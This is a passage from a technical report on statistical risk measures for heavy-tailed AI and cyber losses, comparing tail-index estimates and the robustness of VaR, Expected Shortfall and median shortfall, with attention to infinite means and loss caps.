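The estimated return period of 206 years for a $200 billion event has a standard deviation of 621 years, three times the estimate. Averaging return periods also makes the event look rarer than it is. If half the fits implied one event every 50 years and the other half one every 362 years, the average return period would be 206 years, but the average yearly chance would be about 1 in 88. The 906 years in the last row is probably too low. Going from 100 to 250 times MOVEit multiplies the mean return period by 2.3, but going from 250 to 1,000 times multiplies it by only 1.9. With an average of pure power laws, the second factor would be larger than the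 first, because the second step is larger.

Henderson and colleagues conclude that cyber has an "apparent stability as a risk class". They note that insurers survived five natural disasters in the past 20 years that each cost more than $100 billion. They also argue that a pure power law may be too pessimistic, because people react to a spreading attack. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, companies not yet infected switched off their computers.

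If the power law holds, the ratio between size and frequency is stable, but the losses themselves would still be very unstable. With an α of 0.74, each tenfold band of losses adds about 1.8 times as much to the expected yearly loss as the band below it, so most of the expected loss comes from events larger than any on record. Five years of claims also cannot show that the ratio stays the same for two centuries. The model fits even the past poorly. It implies one event of ten times MOVEit's size every 28 years, but Henderson and colleagues count nine since 1998 if MOVEit cost $1 billion. They reply that most of the damage occurred before 2005, and that only one event since then was ten times as costly as CrowdStrike. This implies that the frequency of large events has changed.

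The estimate is also for the number of victims, not dollar losses. If an event with ten times as many victims costs only five times as much, losses grow as the number of victims to the power 0.7, and the tail index for dollars is 0.74/0.7, or 1.06. The mean loss would then be finite. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that large data breaches cost less per record than small ones. An event also cannot harm more companies than exist, so the power law for victim counts must be truncated at some size.

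### Tail indices in other fields

Cyber is far from the only risk with estimates of α around 1. The review by Chen and Wang includes these:

| Losses | Tail index α |
|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Detected fraud at companies | 0.65 |
| Some wind catastrophes | about 0.7 |
| Operational losses at banks, by business line | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Marine losses at a French insurer | about 0.9 |
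| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Fire losses from a Belgian reinsurance broker | about 1 |
| Major damage insurance, Swiss regulator's default values | 1 to 2 |

Operational losses come from causes such as fraud, staff errors and failed systems, and banks must hold capital against them. The estimated tail index is below 1, which implies an infinite mean, for six of the eight business lines, but the difference from 1 is statistically significant for only two. Chen and Wang also looked specifically for cases where infinite-mean models are useful, so their list cannot show how common such cases are. It does show that an infinite mean is a serious possibility for accidents and technical failures, the categories most like AI harm.

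For cyber losses, Eling and colleagues used two commercial databases with dollar amounts, Advisen and SAS, and a public list of data breaches from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. They separated malicious incidents from negligent ones. These are their preferred estimates, with 95% intervals:

| Data | Tail observations | Tail index α |
|---|---|---|
| Advisen, malicious, dollars | 87 | 0.90 (0.63 to 1.17) |
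| Advisen, negligent, dollars | 34 | 0.64 (0.33 to 0.94) |
| SAS, malicious, dollars | 67 | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.29) |
| SAS, negligent, dollars | 43 | 1.15 (0.66 to 1.64) |
| Clearinghouse, malicious, records | 572 | 0.43 (0.38 to 0.48) |
| Clearinghouse, negligent, records | 1,218 | 0.50 (0.46 to 0.54) |

Eling and colleagues conclude that cyber risk has an infinite mean in most cases. The evidence is strong for the number of records exposed but much weaker for dollar losses, where only one of the four intervals lies entirely below 1. The Advisen data contain 2,476 malicious incidents with known losses, but the rule for choosing the threshold left only 87 in the tail.

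For AI incidents, a count of affected users or exposed conversations is easier to obtain than a dollar loss, but its tail may be much heavier. An analyst who uses the count as a proxy for dollars could conclude that the mean dollar loss is infinite when it is finite.

### The French complaints

The strongest evidence for a finite mean comes from a far larger dataset. Dacorogna and colleagues analysed 60,985 cyber crime complaints that stated a loss. Victims filed them between July 2015 and April 2019 with the Gendarmerie Nationale, the French police force for rural and suburban areas. About 87% of the complaints concerned fraud, and the average loss was €3,476. The researchers also reviewed the 1,100 largest losses individually.

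They fitted a single curve to the whole distribution, with a lognormal body and a generalised Pareto tail, and used an algorithm to find where the two meet instead of choosing a threshold by eye. The tail began at about €10,000, with an α of 1.24. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the fit ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the complaints each time, and obtained a 95% range for α of 1.21 to 1.26. They concluded that the expected loss is most probably finite, which they regard as necessary for insurance.

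That range reflects changes in the sample but not in the method. A maximum-likelihood fit to the 2,994 losses above the same threshold gives a ξ of 0.983 (range 0.930 to 1.036), equivalent to an α of 1.02 (0.97 to 1.08), so an infinite mean remains possible. The Hill estimate of α for the same tail is 1.04. Dacorogna and colleagues report an interval for it equivalent to 0.73 to 1.82, although their own formula with 2,994 losses gives about 1.00 to 1.08.

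They prefer their algorithm because it follows the very largest losses more closely, whereas the other two fits make the far tail too heavy. This is a good reason, but their model underestimates VaR at the 99.5% level, giving 13 times the average loss when the observed figure is 25 times. Victims also tend to report round numbers, which creates artificial jumps in the data.

ES is about five times VaR with the algorithm's ξ of 0.81 but about 59 times VaR with the maximum-likelihood ξ of 0.983, and nearly 61,000 complaints are not enough to tell which estimate is right.

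These complaints are also an imperfect guide to catastrophes. A person can lose only what they own or can borrow, which limits the size of most individual frauds. And each victim files a separate complaint, so a large loss with a common cause is recorded as many smaller ones.

### A record of cyber catastrophes

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) organises losses by event instead. It lists 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Together they cost about $356 billion, more than four fifths of it from before 2005. The largest are the computer worms SoBig, at $73 billion, and MyDoom, at $72.8 billion. NotPetya, which the press often calls the costliest cyber attack in history, ranks tenth at $13 billion.

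Applying the Hill formula to all 24 events, with the $800 million cut-off as the threshold, gives an α of about 0.5. But if the losses followed a power law with that α across the whole range, Newman's rule would put the largest of 24 near $460 billion, over six times the actual maximum. Using only the nine largest events, with the tenth as the threshold, raises α to about 1.3. This increase suggests that the tail becomes lighter at large sizes, as it does in a lognormal or truncated power law. However, the second estimate uses only nine losses, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.1.

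The loss amounts are too rough to rely on heavily. Johansmeyer gathered 93 estimates from 20 sources, many of them popular articles that repeat one another. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, the only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion", and he chose $1 billion, before adjusting for inflation, calling the choice "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". Several of the largest figures rely on estimates from mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of exaggerating. If it did, the true losses were smaller, which would strengthen his conclusion that cyber catastrophes are manageable.

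Johansmeyer also argues that there is a limit on cyber losses because much of the damage from an attack is reversible, whereas after a hurricane crews must clear debris and reach tens of thousands of sites to make repairs. The argument applies to outages at AI providers, but not to deaths or to money that an AI agent has paid to a thief.

### How a threshold could produce a heavy tail

Data on other risks can suggest a range for α, but they do not explain why AI losses would have a heavy tail. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a mechanism based on catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change abruptly when a condition changes slightly.

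The model describes an AI system by one number x, such as its degree of misalignment. A control parameter s, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks, varies at random. Below a critical value s*, the system stays in a safe state near x = 0 and causes no loss. Above s*, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a harmful one, where the loss Y is proportional to x^p. Perrier considers two ways the harmful state can depend on the distance s − s*, with opposite implications for the tail.

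In one version, x is proportional to (s − s*)^(−m), so it grows without limit as s approaches s* from above. A loss larger than y then occurs only if s falls in a narrow band just above s*, with a width proportional to y^(−1/(mp)). If s is about equally likely to fall anywhere near s*, the probability of a loss above y is proportional to that width. The loss therefore has a power-law tail with α = 1/(mp), even if s never takes extreme values. This version makes the strange assumption that the worst outcomes come from barely crossing the threshold and that going further past it reduces the harm.

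In the other version, x is proportional to (s − s*)^m, so the harm grows with the distance past the threshold, and a huge loss requires a huge s. If s follows a bell curve and mp is ½, the loss has an even lighter tail than a bell curve. The threshold determines when harm begins, but the loss has a power-law tail only if s has one. If s has a tail index of a, the loss has an index of a/(mp).

Perrier's main theorem combines parts of both versions. It states that a loss above y occurs when s exceeds s* by more than a margin that shrinks to zero as y grows. In the first version the margin does shrink, but losses above y occur when s exceeds s* by less than the margin. In the second they occur when s exceeds s* by more than the margin, but the margin grows with y. Taken literally, the theorem implies that the chance of a loss above y levels off at the chance of crossing the threshold as y grows.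 The worked example, a system with potential x³ − sx, belongs to the second version because its stable state grows from zero without a jump as s rises above zero.

The first version still shows that a heavy tail can arise from ordinary variation near a tipping point. Whether the mean is infinite depends on the exponents. With m = ½, α is 2 if the loss is proportional to x, 1 if proportional to x², and 0.67 if proportional to x³. Perrier does not estimate these exponents for any real AI system, and considers it an open question what the control parameter would measure.

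## Choosing a risk measure that can be estimated

Estimates of α for cyber losses lie on both sides of 1, so anyone choosing a risk measure for AI losses has to allow for an infinite mean. Assuming that losses are bounded makes every convex risk measure finite and continuous, but this guarantee covers a kind of error that matters little for catastrophes.

### What the guarantee for bounded losses covers

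Suppose that two bounded losses X and Y never differ by more than c dollars in any scenario. Then X ≤ Y + c, and so

ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y + c) = ρ(Y) + c.

Swapping X and Y gives ρ(Y) ≤ ρ(X) + c, so ρ(X) and ρ(Y) differ by at most c. The proof uses only monotonicity and the dollar-for-dollar rule, so it also holds for VaR. *Loss-based risk measures* (Cont, Deguest and He, 2011) studies measures that count losses but not gains, such as the margin a clearing house demands from its members. These measures break the dollar-for-dollar rule, but monotonicity and convexity are enough to prove that they are continuous.

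The guarantee is useful for small errors that affect every loss. If a database rounds each loss to the nearest $1,000, no convex risk measure changes by more than $500.

The guarantee is much less useful for rare events, because c is the largest change in any outcome, however improbable that outcome is. Raising the costliest of the 100 invented incidents from $10 million to $1 billion changes one outcome by $990 million, so the guarantee limits the change in the measure only to $990 million, whereas ES at the 95% level rose by $198 million. Sampling error and a misjudged tail both give large losses the wrong probability, and the guarantee then allows an error as large as the losses themselves.

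### Hampel's test

The statistician Frank Hampel proposed a definition of robustness that does take account of probability. It starts from a distance between distributions, usually the Lévy distance. Two distributions with cumulative probabilities F(x) and G(x) are within ε of each other if

F(x − ε) − ε ≤ G(x) ≤ F(x + ε) + ε for every x.

A distribution stays within this distance if every loss moves by up to ε, or if up to ε of its probability moves to any other loss, however large.

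An estimate is robust at F if a small enough change in F has only a small effect on the distribution of the estimate, for all sufficiently large samples. By Hampel's theorem, an estimate that converges to the true value is robust at F exactly when the risk measure is continuous at F. We can therefore check robustness by changing F slightly and seeing whether the risk measure jumps.

The mean can change greatly when the loss distribution barely changes. If we move a probability of δ from small losses to a loss of 1/δ², the distribution changes by at most δ, but the mean rises by about 1/δ. The mean therefore rises by about 1,000 when δ is one in a thousand and by about a million when δ is one in a million.

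Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, showed that coherent measures fail in the same way. They considered weighted averages of VaR at different levels. Such an average is coherent only if the weights never fall as the losses get worse. A coherent average, such as ES, must therefore give weight to the most extreme losses, which makes it discontinuous at every distribution. Krätschmer and colleagues summarise the result as showing that no law-invariant coherent measure passes Hampel's test.

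VaR is stable wherever the quantile is unique. In the invented record, the 95% quantile is not unique, so a tiny change in the probabilities can move VaR from $200,000 to $500,000.

Cont and colleagues compared VaR and ES using 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio at the bank Société Générale. At the 99% level, VaR was $8.887 million and ES was slightly higher, at $9.291 million. Adding one more loss had a limited effect on VaR, however large the loss, but the effect on ES grew in proportion to the loss. By their formula, each extra dollar in the added loss raises ES by about ten cents. A $20 million loss adds about $1.1 million to ES, and a $1 billion loss adds about $99 million.

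VaR loses this advantage when the analyst doesn't read it directly from the data. Cont and colleagues found that if the analyst fits a normal distribution first, the sensitivity of VaR grows with the square of the added loss. Extrapolating from a power law is risky too. If k of n losses exceed a threshold u, the fitted VaR is

VaR(p) = u × (k / (n(1 − p)))^(1/α).

For the invented record, with u at $200,000 and the Hill estimate of α, this gives a VaR of about $760 million at the 99.9% level. If the costliest incident had cost $1 billion instead of $10 million, the VaR would be about $28 billion. VaR estimates are stable at levels where the record contains many larger losses, but the levels that matter for catastrophes are usually higher.

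### A distance that takes account of the tail

Krätschmer and colleagues argue that Hampel's test is wrong for risk measurement, because a measure can pass it only if it is nearly insensitive to the tail. For example, if every loss above the 99.9% quantile of a Pareto distribution with α = 0.7 is replaced with that quantile, the new distribution is within 0.001 of the old one, but its mean is about 62θ instead of infinite. A measure that passes the test has to give such distributions nearly the same value.

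Passing Hampel's test may not make the estimate any steadier either. Cont and colleagues propose a measure that passes the test by averaging VaR over a range of levels and leaving out the most extreme ones. But they point out that if the omitted share is smaller than 1/n, the estimate from n losses is indistinguishable from ES. If we compute ES at the 95% level for the invented record but leave out the worst millionth of the distribution, we get $2,999,860 instead of $3 million. If the costliest incident had cost $1 billion, we would get $200.98 million instead of $201 million. The two estimates are equally unstable, although only the one that leaves out the worst millionth counts as robust. This can happen because Hampel's definition concerns sufficiently large samples, which here means millions of incidents.

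Krätschmer and colleagues keep Hampel's definition but change the distance. Theirs adds a second term to a standard distance much like Lévy's:

distance = standard distance + |difference between the average values of X^p/p|.

With p = 1, two distributions are close only if their means are close, so moving a probability of δ to a loss of 1/δ² is no longer a small change. A larger p makes the distance more sensitive to the tail, so more risk measures are continuous with respect to it and count as robust.

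Their definition also requires that, as M grows, the part of the average of X^p that comes from losses above M shrinks to zero at least as fast as some common rate for every distribution in the set. Without this condition, the set could include, for every k, a loss of k dollars with probability 1/k and zero otherwise. The mean is $1 for every k, but if k is a million, a record of 100 incidents will almost certainly contain only zeros. For any longer record we can choose a larger k, so no sample size is large enough to estimate the mean reliably across the whole set.

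For Pareto losses with α above 1, the share of the mean that comes from losses above M is (M/θ)^(1−α). Half the mean comes from losses above 4θ when α = 1.5, above 32θ when α = 1.2 and above 1,024θ when α = 1.1. The set of all Pareto distributions with the same θ meets the requirement for p = 1 if α is restricted to values of at least 1.2, but not if α can take any value above 1. *Robustness regions for measures of risk aggregation* shows that law-invariant convex measures are also robust on the set of losses whose average square stays below a common bound, but this set excludes every power law with an α of 2 or less.

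So the robustness of ES depends on knowing in advance that α is safely above 1, which even the cyber data do not establish.

### From bounded losses to unbounded ones

We must define a convex risk measure for unbounded losses before we can grade it by the tails it can handle. A theorem by Filipović and Svindland, the starting point of *Law-invariant risk measures* (Koch-Medina and Munari, 2014), shows that every law-invariant convex measure on bounded losses extends to losses with a finite mean in exactly one way that keeps it convex and never lets its value jump upwards in the limit. For a positive loss X, we can find the value of the extended measure by computing ρ(min(X, M)) and letting M grow.

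The limit may be infinite. For example, the entropic risk measure is

ρ(X) = (1/b) × ln E[e^(bX)],

where E denotes the average and b sets how strongly the measure penalises large losses. For a Pareto loss with a cap of M, it is at least M − (α/b) × ln(M/θ). With θ at $1 million, α = 2 and b = 1 per million dollars, a cap of $1 billion gives at least $986 million, and a cap of $10 billion gives at least $9.98 billion. The result is practically the cap itself, even though losses with α = 2 have a mean of only $2 million.

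Koch-Medina and Munari therefore look for the largest class of losses on which each measure stays finite and continuous. They describe this class by the smallest order p for which the measure is finite for every loss X with a finite average of X^p. This order can be any number from 1 upwards, but for some measures, such as the largest possible loss, no order is high enough. If a $1 million loss has a probability of 1/n, the average of X^p shrinks to zero as n grows, whatever p is, but the largest possible loss is always $1 million.

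### The index of qualitative robustness

For law-invariant convex measures, Krätschmer and colleagues prove that finiteness and their version of robustness go together. A measure is robust in the distance with order p exactly when it is finite for every loss with a finite average of X^p. They define the index of qualitative robustness as

index = 1 / (the smallest p ≥ 1 for which the measure is finite on all such losses).

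A risk measure with a higher index tolerates a heavier tail. Convex measures have an index of at most 1, while Hampel's robustness corresponds to an infinite index.

Several of their examples are distortion measures, which change the probability of exceeding each amount before adding up. For a positive loss, a distortion measure is

ρ(X) = ∫ g(P(X > x)) dx, with x running from 0 to infinity,

where g rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. With g(t) = t this is the mean. ES at level q uses g(t) = t/(1 − q), up to a maximum of 1. The power distortion raises that ratio to a power β between 0 and 1, which puts more weight on the most extreme losses.

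MINMAXVAR, a measure used in pricing, has g(t) = 1 − (1 − t^(1/(1+λ)))^(1+γ). Raising each exceedance probability to the power 1/(1+λ) makes the tail heavier. When γ is a whole number, the measure is the expected value of the largest of 1 + γ independent losses drawn from this heavier-tailed distribution.

On a Pareto tail, the probability of a loss above x is (θ/x)^α. The power distortion, whose index is β, turns this into a multiple of x^(−αβ), and the area under that curve is finite only if αβ is greater than 1. Other distortion measures are likewise finite when α times their index is above 1 and infinite when it is below 1.

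The table applies the rule to α = 1.5 and to α = 0.74, which Henderson and colleagues estimated for the number of victims in a cyber event. The one-sided moment measure is not a distortion measure, but we can check it directly. It equals the mean plus a multiple of the p-th root of the average p-th power of the excess over the mean.

| Measure | Index | α = 1.5 | α = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | Finite | Infinite |
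| ES | 1 | Finite | Infinite |
| One-sided moment measure of order p | 1/p | Finite if p is below 1.5 | Infinite |
| Power distortion | β | Finite if β is above 0.67 | Infinite |
| MINMAXVAR | 1/(1+λ) | Finite if λ is below 0.5 | Infinite |
| Entropic | 0 | Infinite | Infinite |

The extra sensitivity of the power distortion is a drawback even where the measure is finite. For a Pareto loss, the measure equals αβ/(αβ − 1) times VaR, so β has the same effect as lowering the tail index from α to αβ. At α = 1.5, ES is three times VaR, while a power distortion with β = 0.8 is six times VaR.

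A serious practical limitation of the index is that it depends only on how a measure treats the far end of the tail, so ES at any level has the same index as the mean. But the 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss that raised the mean by about $100 million would raise ES by about $10 billion at the 99% level and by about $100 billion at the 99.9% level. The index is useful for ruling measures out, but an analyst who has narrowed the choice to ES still has to choose a level.

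### Why convex measures fail when the mean is infinite

Every entry in the last column of the table is infinite. Choosing another convex measure would not help, because a law-invariant convex measure is always at least the mean plus the constant ρ(0), which is usually zero.

In this example, the loss X is $0, $0 and $30 million in three equally likely scenarios. Moving the $30 million to each scenario in turn gives three versions of X with the same distribution, so a law-invariant measure ρ assigns them the same risk. The average of the three versions is a loss of exactly $10 million in every scenario, and by convexity its risk cannot be higher than theirs. So ρ(X) is at least $10 million + ρ(0), the mean loss plus the constant ρ(0).

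The same rotation works for a list of n losses, so the plug-in estimate of any law-invariant convex measure is at least as large as the sample average, again apart from ρ(0). When α is 1 or less, the sample average grows without limit as incidents accumulate, so the estimate does too.

Giving up law invariance does not necessarily help. A measure that takes the worst result over several probability models, such as those Föllmer and Weber describe, is still infinite if any model with a finite penalty implies an infinite mean. The analyst can avoid this only by excluding such models, but the measure was supposed to inform that decision about the tail.

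VaR and the average of VaR over a limited range of levels both remain finite, and Chen and Wang list both among the useful measures for infinite-mean losses. But the average depends heavily on where the range ends, and choosing that endpoint is much like choosing a cap. For a Pareto loss with α = 0.74, averaging over the worst 5% of cases gives about 1,290θ if we leave out the worst 1 in 10,000, and about 7,140θ if we leave out only the worst one in a million.

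### Finite does not mean quickly estimated

The plug-in estimate of a law-invariant convex risk measure converges when the measure is finite. Krätschmer and colleagues prove this even for losses that depend on one another over time, provided that the process producing them does not change and a long enough record reflects all of its behaviour. Past market returns might roughly satisfy these conditions, but AI incidents probably don't, because AI systems and their uses change from year to year.

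Newman's rule for the largest loss shows why convergence can be so slow. The largest of n losses contributes about θ × n^(1/α − 1) to the average. When α is between 1 and 2, the total error of the average is typically about this size. At α = 1.2, the error therefore shrinks as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 (2⁶) times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes a million times as much. An analyst with 1,000 AI incidents would need 64,000 to halve the error, over three times the number of entries in the OECD's monitor.

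The usual margins of error are too narrow when α is below 2, because the error of an average then follows a heavy-tailed stable distribution instead of a bell curve, as Chen and Wang explain.

ES converges at the same rate as the mean, but its error is larger because at the 99% level only one loss in a hundred counts. Measures with a lower index converge more slowly. By similar reasoning, the error of a power distortion shrinks as n^(−(β − 1/α)). At α = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as much data for ES and about 180 times as much for a power distortion with β = 0.8.

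### Losses that may strike together

So far, VaR has been the steadier measure within the range of the data. The comparison changes when an insurer or regulator adds up losses from many firms without knowing how the losses are related. This problem is central for AI because so many firms depend on models from the same three companies.

Embrechts, Wang and Wang (2014), in *Aggregation-Robustness and Model Uncertainty of Regulatory Risk Measures*, assume that the analyst knows the distribution of each firm's loss but not how the losses depend on each other. They call a risk measure aggregation-robust if it changes only slightly whenever a change in this dependence slightly changes the distribution of the total loss. ES has this property, but VaR does not.

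Their counterexample, put in dollars, has two losses, each equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $1 million. Suppose both always fall in the same half of that range and mirror each other within it, so that the total is either exactly $500,000 or exactly $1.5 million, with equal probability. VaR at the 50% level is $500,000. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the losses are instead independent. VaR doubles to $1 million, and it would do so even if the chance were one in a billion. ES at the same level falls by less than $2,000 from $1.5 million. Embrechts and colleagues extend the example to other levels.

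ES passes because the separate distributions control the tail of the total. No matter how the losses are related, the average total in the worst 1% of cases cannot exceed the sum of each loss's average in its own worst 1%. This gives the common control that Krätschmer and colleagues' definition requires. Embrechts and colleagues acknowledge that VaR is continuous at most distributions risk managers use, so jumps like the one in their example may be uncommon.

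Large changes in dependence may matter more. Embrechts and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest values that VaR and ES could take for totals of Pareto losses with α = 1.5. These are their results at the 97.5% level, with the smallest possible loss, θ, as the unit:

| Number of losses | VaR of the total | ES of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.7 to 130.6 | 103.8 to 172.6 |
| 10 | 21.8 to 291.3 | 166.2 to 345.1 |
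| 20 | 43.5 to 620.8 | 266.2 to 690.3 |

For 20 losses, the highest possible VaR is 14 times the lowest, whereas the highest possible ES is 2.6 times the lowest. The true VaR could be more than two and a half times the sum of the separate VaRs, which is about 234, so that sum is not a cautious estimate even though it corresponds to all the losses moving together.

As the number of losses grows, the highest possible VaR of their total approaches the highest possible ES, which is the sum of the separate ES figures. An insurer that knows each client's loss distribution but not the dependence between losses can therefore use that sum as an upper limit on its portfolio's VaR. For the result to hold, the average of X^k, for some k above 1, must stay below a common bound for all the losses, which is a stronger condition than a finite mean. If α is 1 or less, the sum is infinite and gives no useful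 limit.

Past data may do little to narrow these ranges. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (De Vecchi, Nendel and Streicher, 2024) proves that losses can look independent up to some threshold and move together perfectly above it, even when their overall positive dependence is arbitrarily small. The total loss can then have the same tail risk as if the losses always moved together. Two firms that use the same AI model could have unrelated small failures for years and still suffer their worst losses on the same day. A low correlation in the incident record is therefore not good evidence that the worst losses will occur separately.

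### Value at Risk, Expected Shortfall or median shortfall

Median shortfall, a compromise between VaR and ES, is the median of the losses beyond VaR, while ES is their average. In the invented record, median shortfall at the 95% level is the middle of the five largest losses, $1.2 million, and it would not change if the largest loss rose to $1 billion.

Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, argue that median shortfall would be better than ES for setting bank capital. They start from axioms about how people choose between risks and add a requirement called elicitability. A measure is elicitable if forecasts of it can be scored so that the true value gets the best expected score, which makes it easier to compare forecasts with later losses. Only median shortfall and the mean satisfy both the axioms and elicitability.

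Embrechts and colleagues point out that median shortfall at level p is the same as VaR at level (1 + p)/2, so median shortfall at 99% is VaR at 99.5%. For a Pareto loss it equals 2^(1/α) times VaR at the original level:

| Tail index α | Median shortfall / VaR | ES / VaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 |
| 0.74 | 2.6 | Infinite |

Median shortfall is much easier to estimate than ES when α is near 1, but it gives much less information about the tail. Like VaR, it can rise when an insurer spreads its risk over two firms. Using a higher level only changes the cases in which the measure fails.

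This matters most when the people whose risk is being measured can respond to the measure. Suppose a regulator limits VaR at the 95% level. A firm could accept what it estimates is a 4.9% chance of a $10 million loss and report a VaR of zero. If the true chance is 5.1%, the true VaR is $10 million. The same error would hardly affect ES, which is $9.8 million under the firm's estimate and $10 million under the true probability. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018) finds more generally that when a firm chooses its position to optimise the measure, VaR is generally not robust and ES is, unless an error in the model could make the mean infinite, in which case ES is not robust either.

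Cont, Deguest and He conclude that the choice of risk measure should depend on its purpose. A clearing house that recalculates margins frequently may care most about robustness, because its members would not accept margins that swing from day to day. An investor dividing money between assets may care more about convexity. By that reasoning, an insurer deciding which AI risks to combine should prefer ES, provided it has good evidence that α is comfortably above 1. A limit on what AI developers may risk is also safer if it uses ES rather than VaR, because developers can adjust their behavior to the limit.

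That evidence is missing for AI losses, so VaR and median shortfall are more defensible as estimates. Reporting VaR at several levels gives more information about how bad the worst losses could be than a single figure does. For a power law, VaR at 99.9% is 10^(1/α) times VaR at 99%, or 4.6 times when α is 1.5 and about 22 times when α is 0.74. But with 100 incidents, the 99.9% figure has to come from a fitted tail, so it is only as reliable as the estimate of α.

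## Setting an upper limit on the losses

Capping the losses makes ES finite for every tail index α, including values of 1 or less. The estimate then depends on the cap, so it matters whether the cap comes from a contract, the law, a physical limit or the analyst's judgement.

### Whose loss a cap limits

Suppose an AI agent causes $50 billion of harm. The company that deployed it has $2 billion of assets, no other debts and an insurance policy with a limit of $100 million. The insurer pays $100 million, the owners lose $2 billion, and the victims and the public bear the remaining $47.9 billion.

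| Origin of the cap | Example | Whose loss it limits | Who bears the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Policy limit of $100 million | The insurer's, on that policy | The policyholder and the victims |
| Limited liability | Company assets of $2 billion | The owners' | Victims, creditors and the public |
| Physical limit | World population | Everyone's | Nobody, because no excess is possible |
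| Analyst's assumption | A model with no losses above $1 trillion | Nobody's | Whoever suffers the loss |

A policy limit caps an insurer's loss on one policy, but an insurer sells many policies. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) points out that a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, can hold many capped contracts on the same source of risk. If 1,000 companies each have a $100 million policy and all depend on the same faulty AI model, the fault could trigger claims up to a combined limit of $100 billion.

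Taleb and Cirillo also treat a firm's capitalisation as the maximum it can lose. That limit is right for the owners' losses, but a developer that measured only its own losses would see little difference between a $2 billion accident and a $50 billion one. A regulator should therefore apply the risk measure to the full harm.

Only physical limits cap the total loss to everyone, and they are very high. Losses could exceed a year of world output, which is more than $100 trillion, because an incident could also destroy buildings, savings and future output. The number of deaths cannot exceed the world's population, about 8 billion. The severity scale that Saeri and colleagues used implies a value of $100,000 to $1 million per death, which puts the cap on deaths between $800 trillion and $8 quadrillion in dollar terms.

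### A cap shared by every candidate

Nobody knows the true loss distribution, so an analyst has to consider a set of candidates. Cont and colleagues define robustness relative to such a set, so a measure can be robust for one set and not for another. A common cap M means that no distribution in the set allows a loss above M.

Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2015), in *Domains of weak continuity of statistical functionals with a view toward robust statistics*, show that convex measures can also pass Hampel's original test, without the stricter distance of order p. As with that distance, the part of the average of X^p that comes from very large losses must shrink at a common rate across the set.

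When the candidates share a cap M, none of them has losses above M, so the condition holds for every p. A law-invariant convex risk measure is then robust in Hampel's original sense if, for some p, it is finite for every loss X with a finite average of X^p. ES is one of these measures, and it is more robust here than VaR, which can still jump where the quantile is not unique.

Assuming that each loss is bounded is much weaker than setting a common cap for all losses. The losses from the previous section, k dollars with probability 1/k, are all bounded. As k grows, their distribution gets closer to a guaranteed loss of zero, but the mean stays at $1, so the mean is not robust.

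In their 2012 paper, Krätschmer and colleagues had already proved that leaving out unbounded losses does not make a convex measure more robust. With the stricter distance of order p, such a measure is robust on the set of all bounded losses exactly when it is robust on the set of all losses with a finite average of X^p. Knowing that losses have an upper limit, without knowing what it is, therefore does not make the measure more robust.

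Limiting the candidates to Pareto distributions with an α of at least 1.2 also meets the condition for ES, but it protects the analyst only against errors within that set, such as assuming an α of 1.5 when the true value is 1.3. Adding a small chance of a much larger loss produces a distribution outside the set. Similarly, a guarantee based on a $1 billion cap does not apply if a $2 billion loss is possible.

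### How much a robust estimate can still change

Hampel's definition requires only that a small enough error has a small effect, and "small enough" can mean extremely small. The entropic risk measure also meets the definition when losses have a common cap. With b = 1 per million dollars and a cap of $1 billion, the measure is zero if the loss is certain to be zero. Giving a $1 billion loss a probability of e^(−500), or about 1 in 10^217, raises the measure to $500 million.

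We can get a more useful guarantee by measuring the size of the error in dollars. *Quantitative Statistical Robustness for Tail-Dependent Law Invariant Risk Measures* (Wang, Xu and Ma, 2020) derives explicit limits on how far an error in the distribution can change the plug-in estimate. One of the distances it uses, the Kantorovich distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times how far it moves in dollars.

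ES at level p can change by at most 1/(1 − p) times this distance, because it is an average over only 1 − p of the cases. The expected plug-in estimate can also change by no more than this, for any number of incidents. If we move a probability of δ from small losses to the cap M, the distance is about δM, so ES can change by as much as δM/(1 − p). At the 99% level, with a cap of $10 trillion, an error of one in a million in the probability of the worst loss can change ES by $1 billion.

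### The largest possible loss

The largest possible loss is a convex measure that remains fragile even with a common cap. The theorem does not cover it, because no order p is high enough to keep it finite. If a loss that was certain to be zero gains a one-in-a-trillion chance of being $10 trillion, ES at the 99% level rises only to $1,000, but the largest possible loss rises to $10 trillion.

*Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (2024) also finds that expected shortfall (ES) at any level below 100% is continuous along sequences of losses that share an upper limit and converge with probability one. At 100%, ES equals the largest possible loss, which is not continuous in this sense.

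Some risk measures include a share of the largest possible loss. Krätschmer and colleagues give a formula that splits a convex distortion measure into a weighted average of VaRs and a multiple of the worst case. The multiple equals the jump in the distortion function g at zero. Suppose a regulator sets capital at 90% of ES plus 10% of the largest possible loss. If losses are capped at $10 trillion, the second part is $1 trillion, however small the probability of a loss at the cap, as long as it is above zero. But if losses below the cap follow a Pareto distribution with θ = $1 million and α = 0.74, the largest of 100 incidents is typically around $500 million, so the plug-in estimate of that part is about $50 million.

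### Expected Shortfall with a cap

The same Pareto distribution shows how much the cap affects ES. Suppose every incident costs at least $1 million, and the analyst records any loss above M as a loss of exactly M. If v is the VaR and lies below M, then

ES = v + ∫ (v/x)^α dx, with x running from v to M,

because (v/x)^α is the probability that a loss exceeds x, given that it exceeds v. For any α other than 1, this gives

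ES = (v^α M^(1−α) − αv) / (1 − α).

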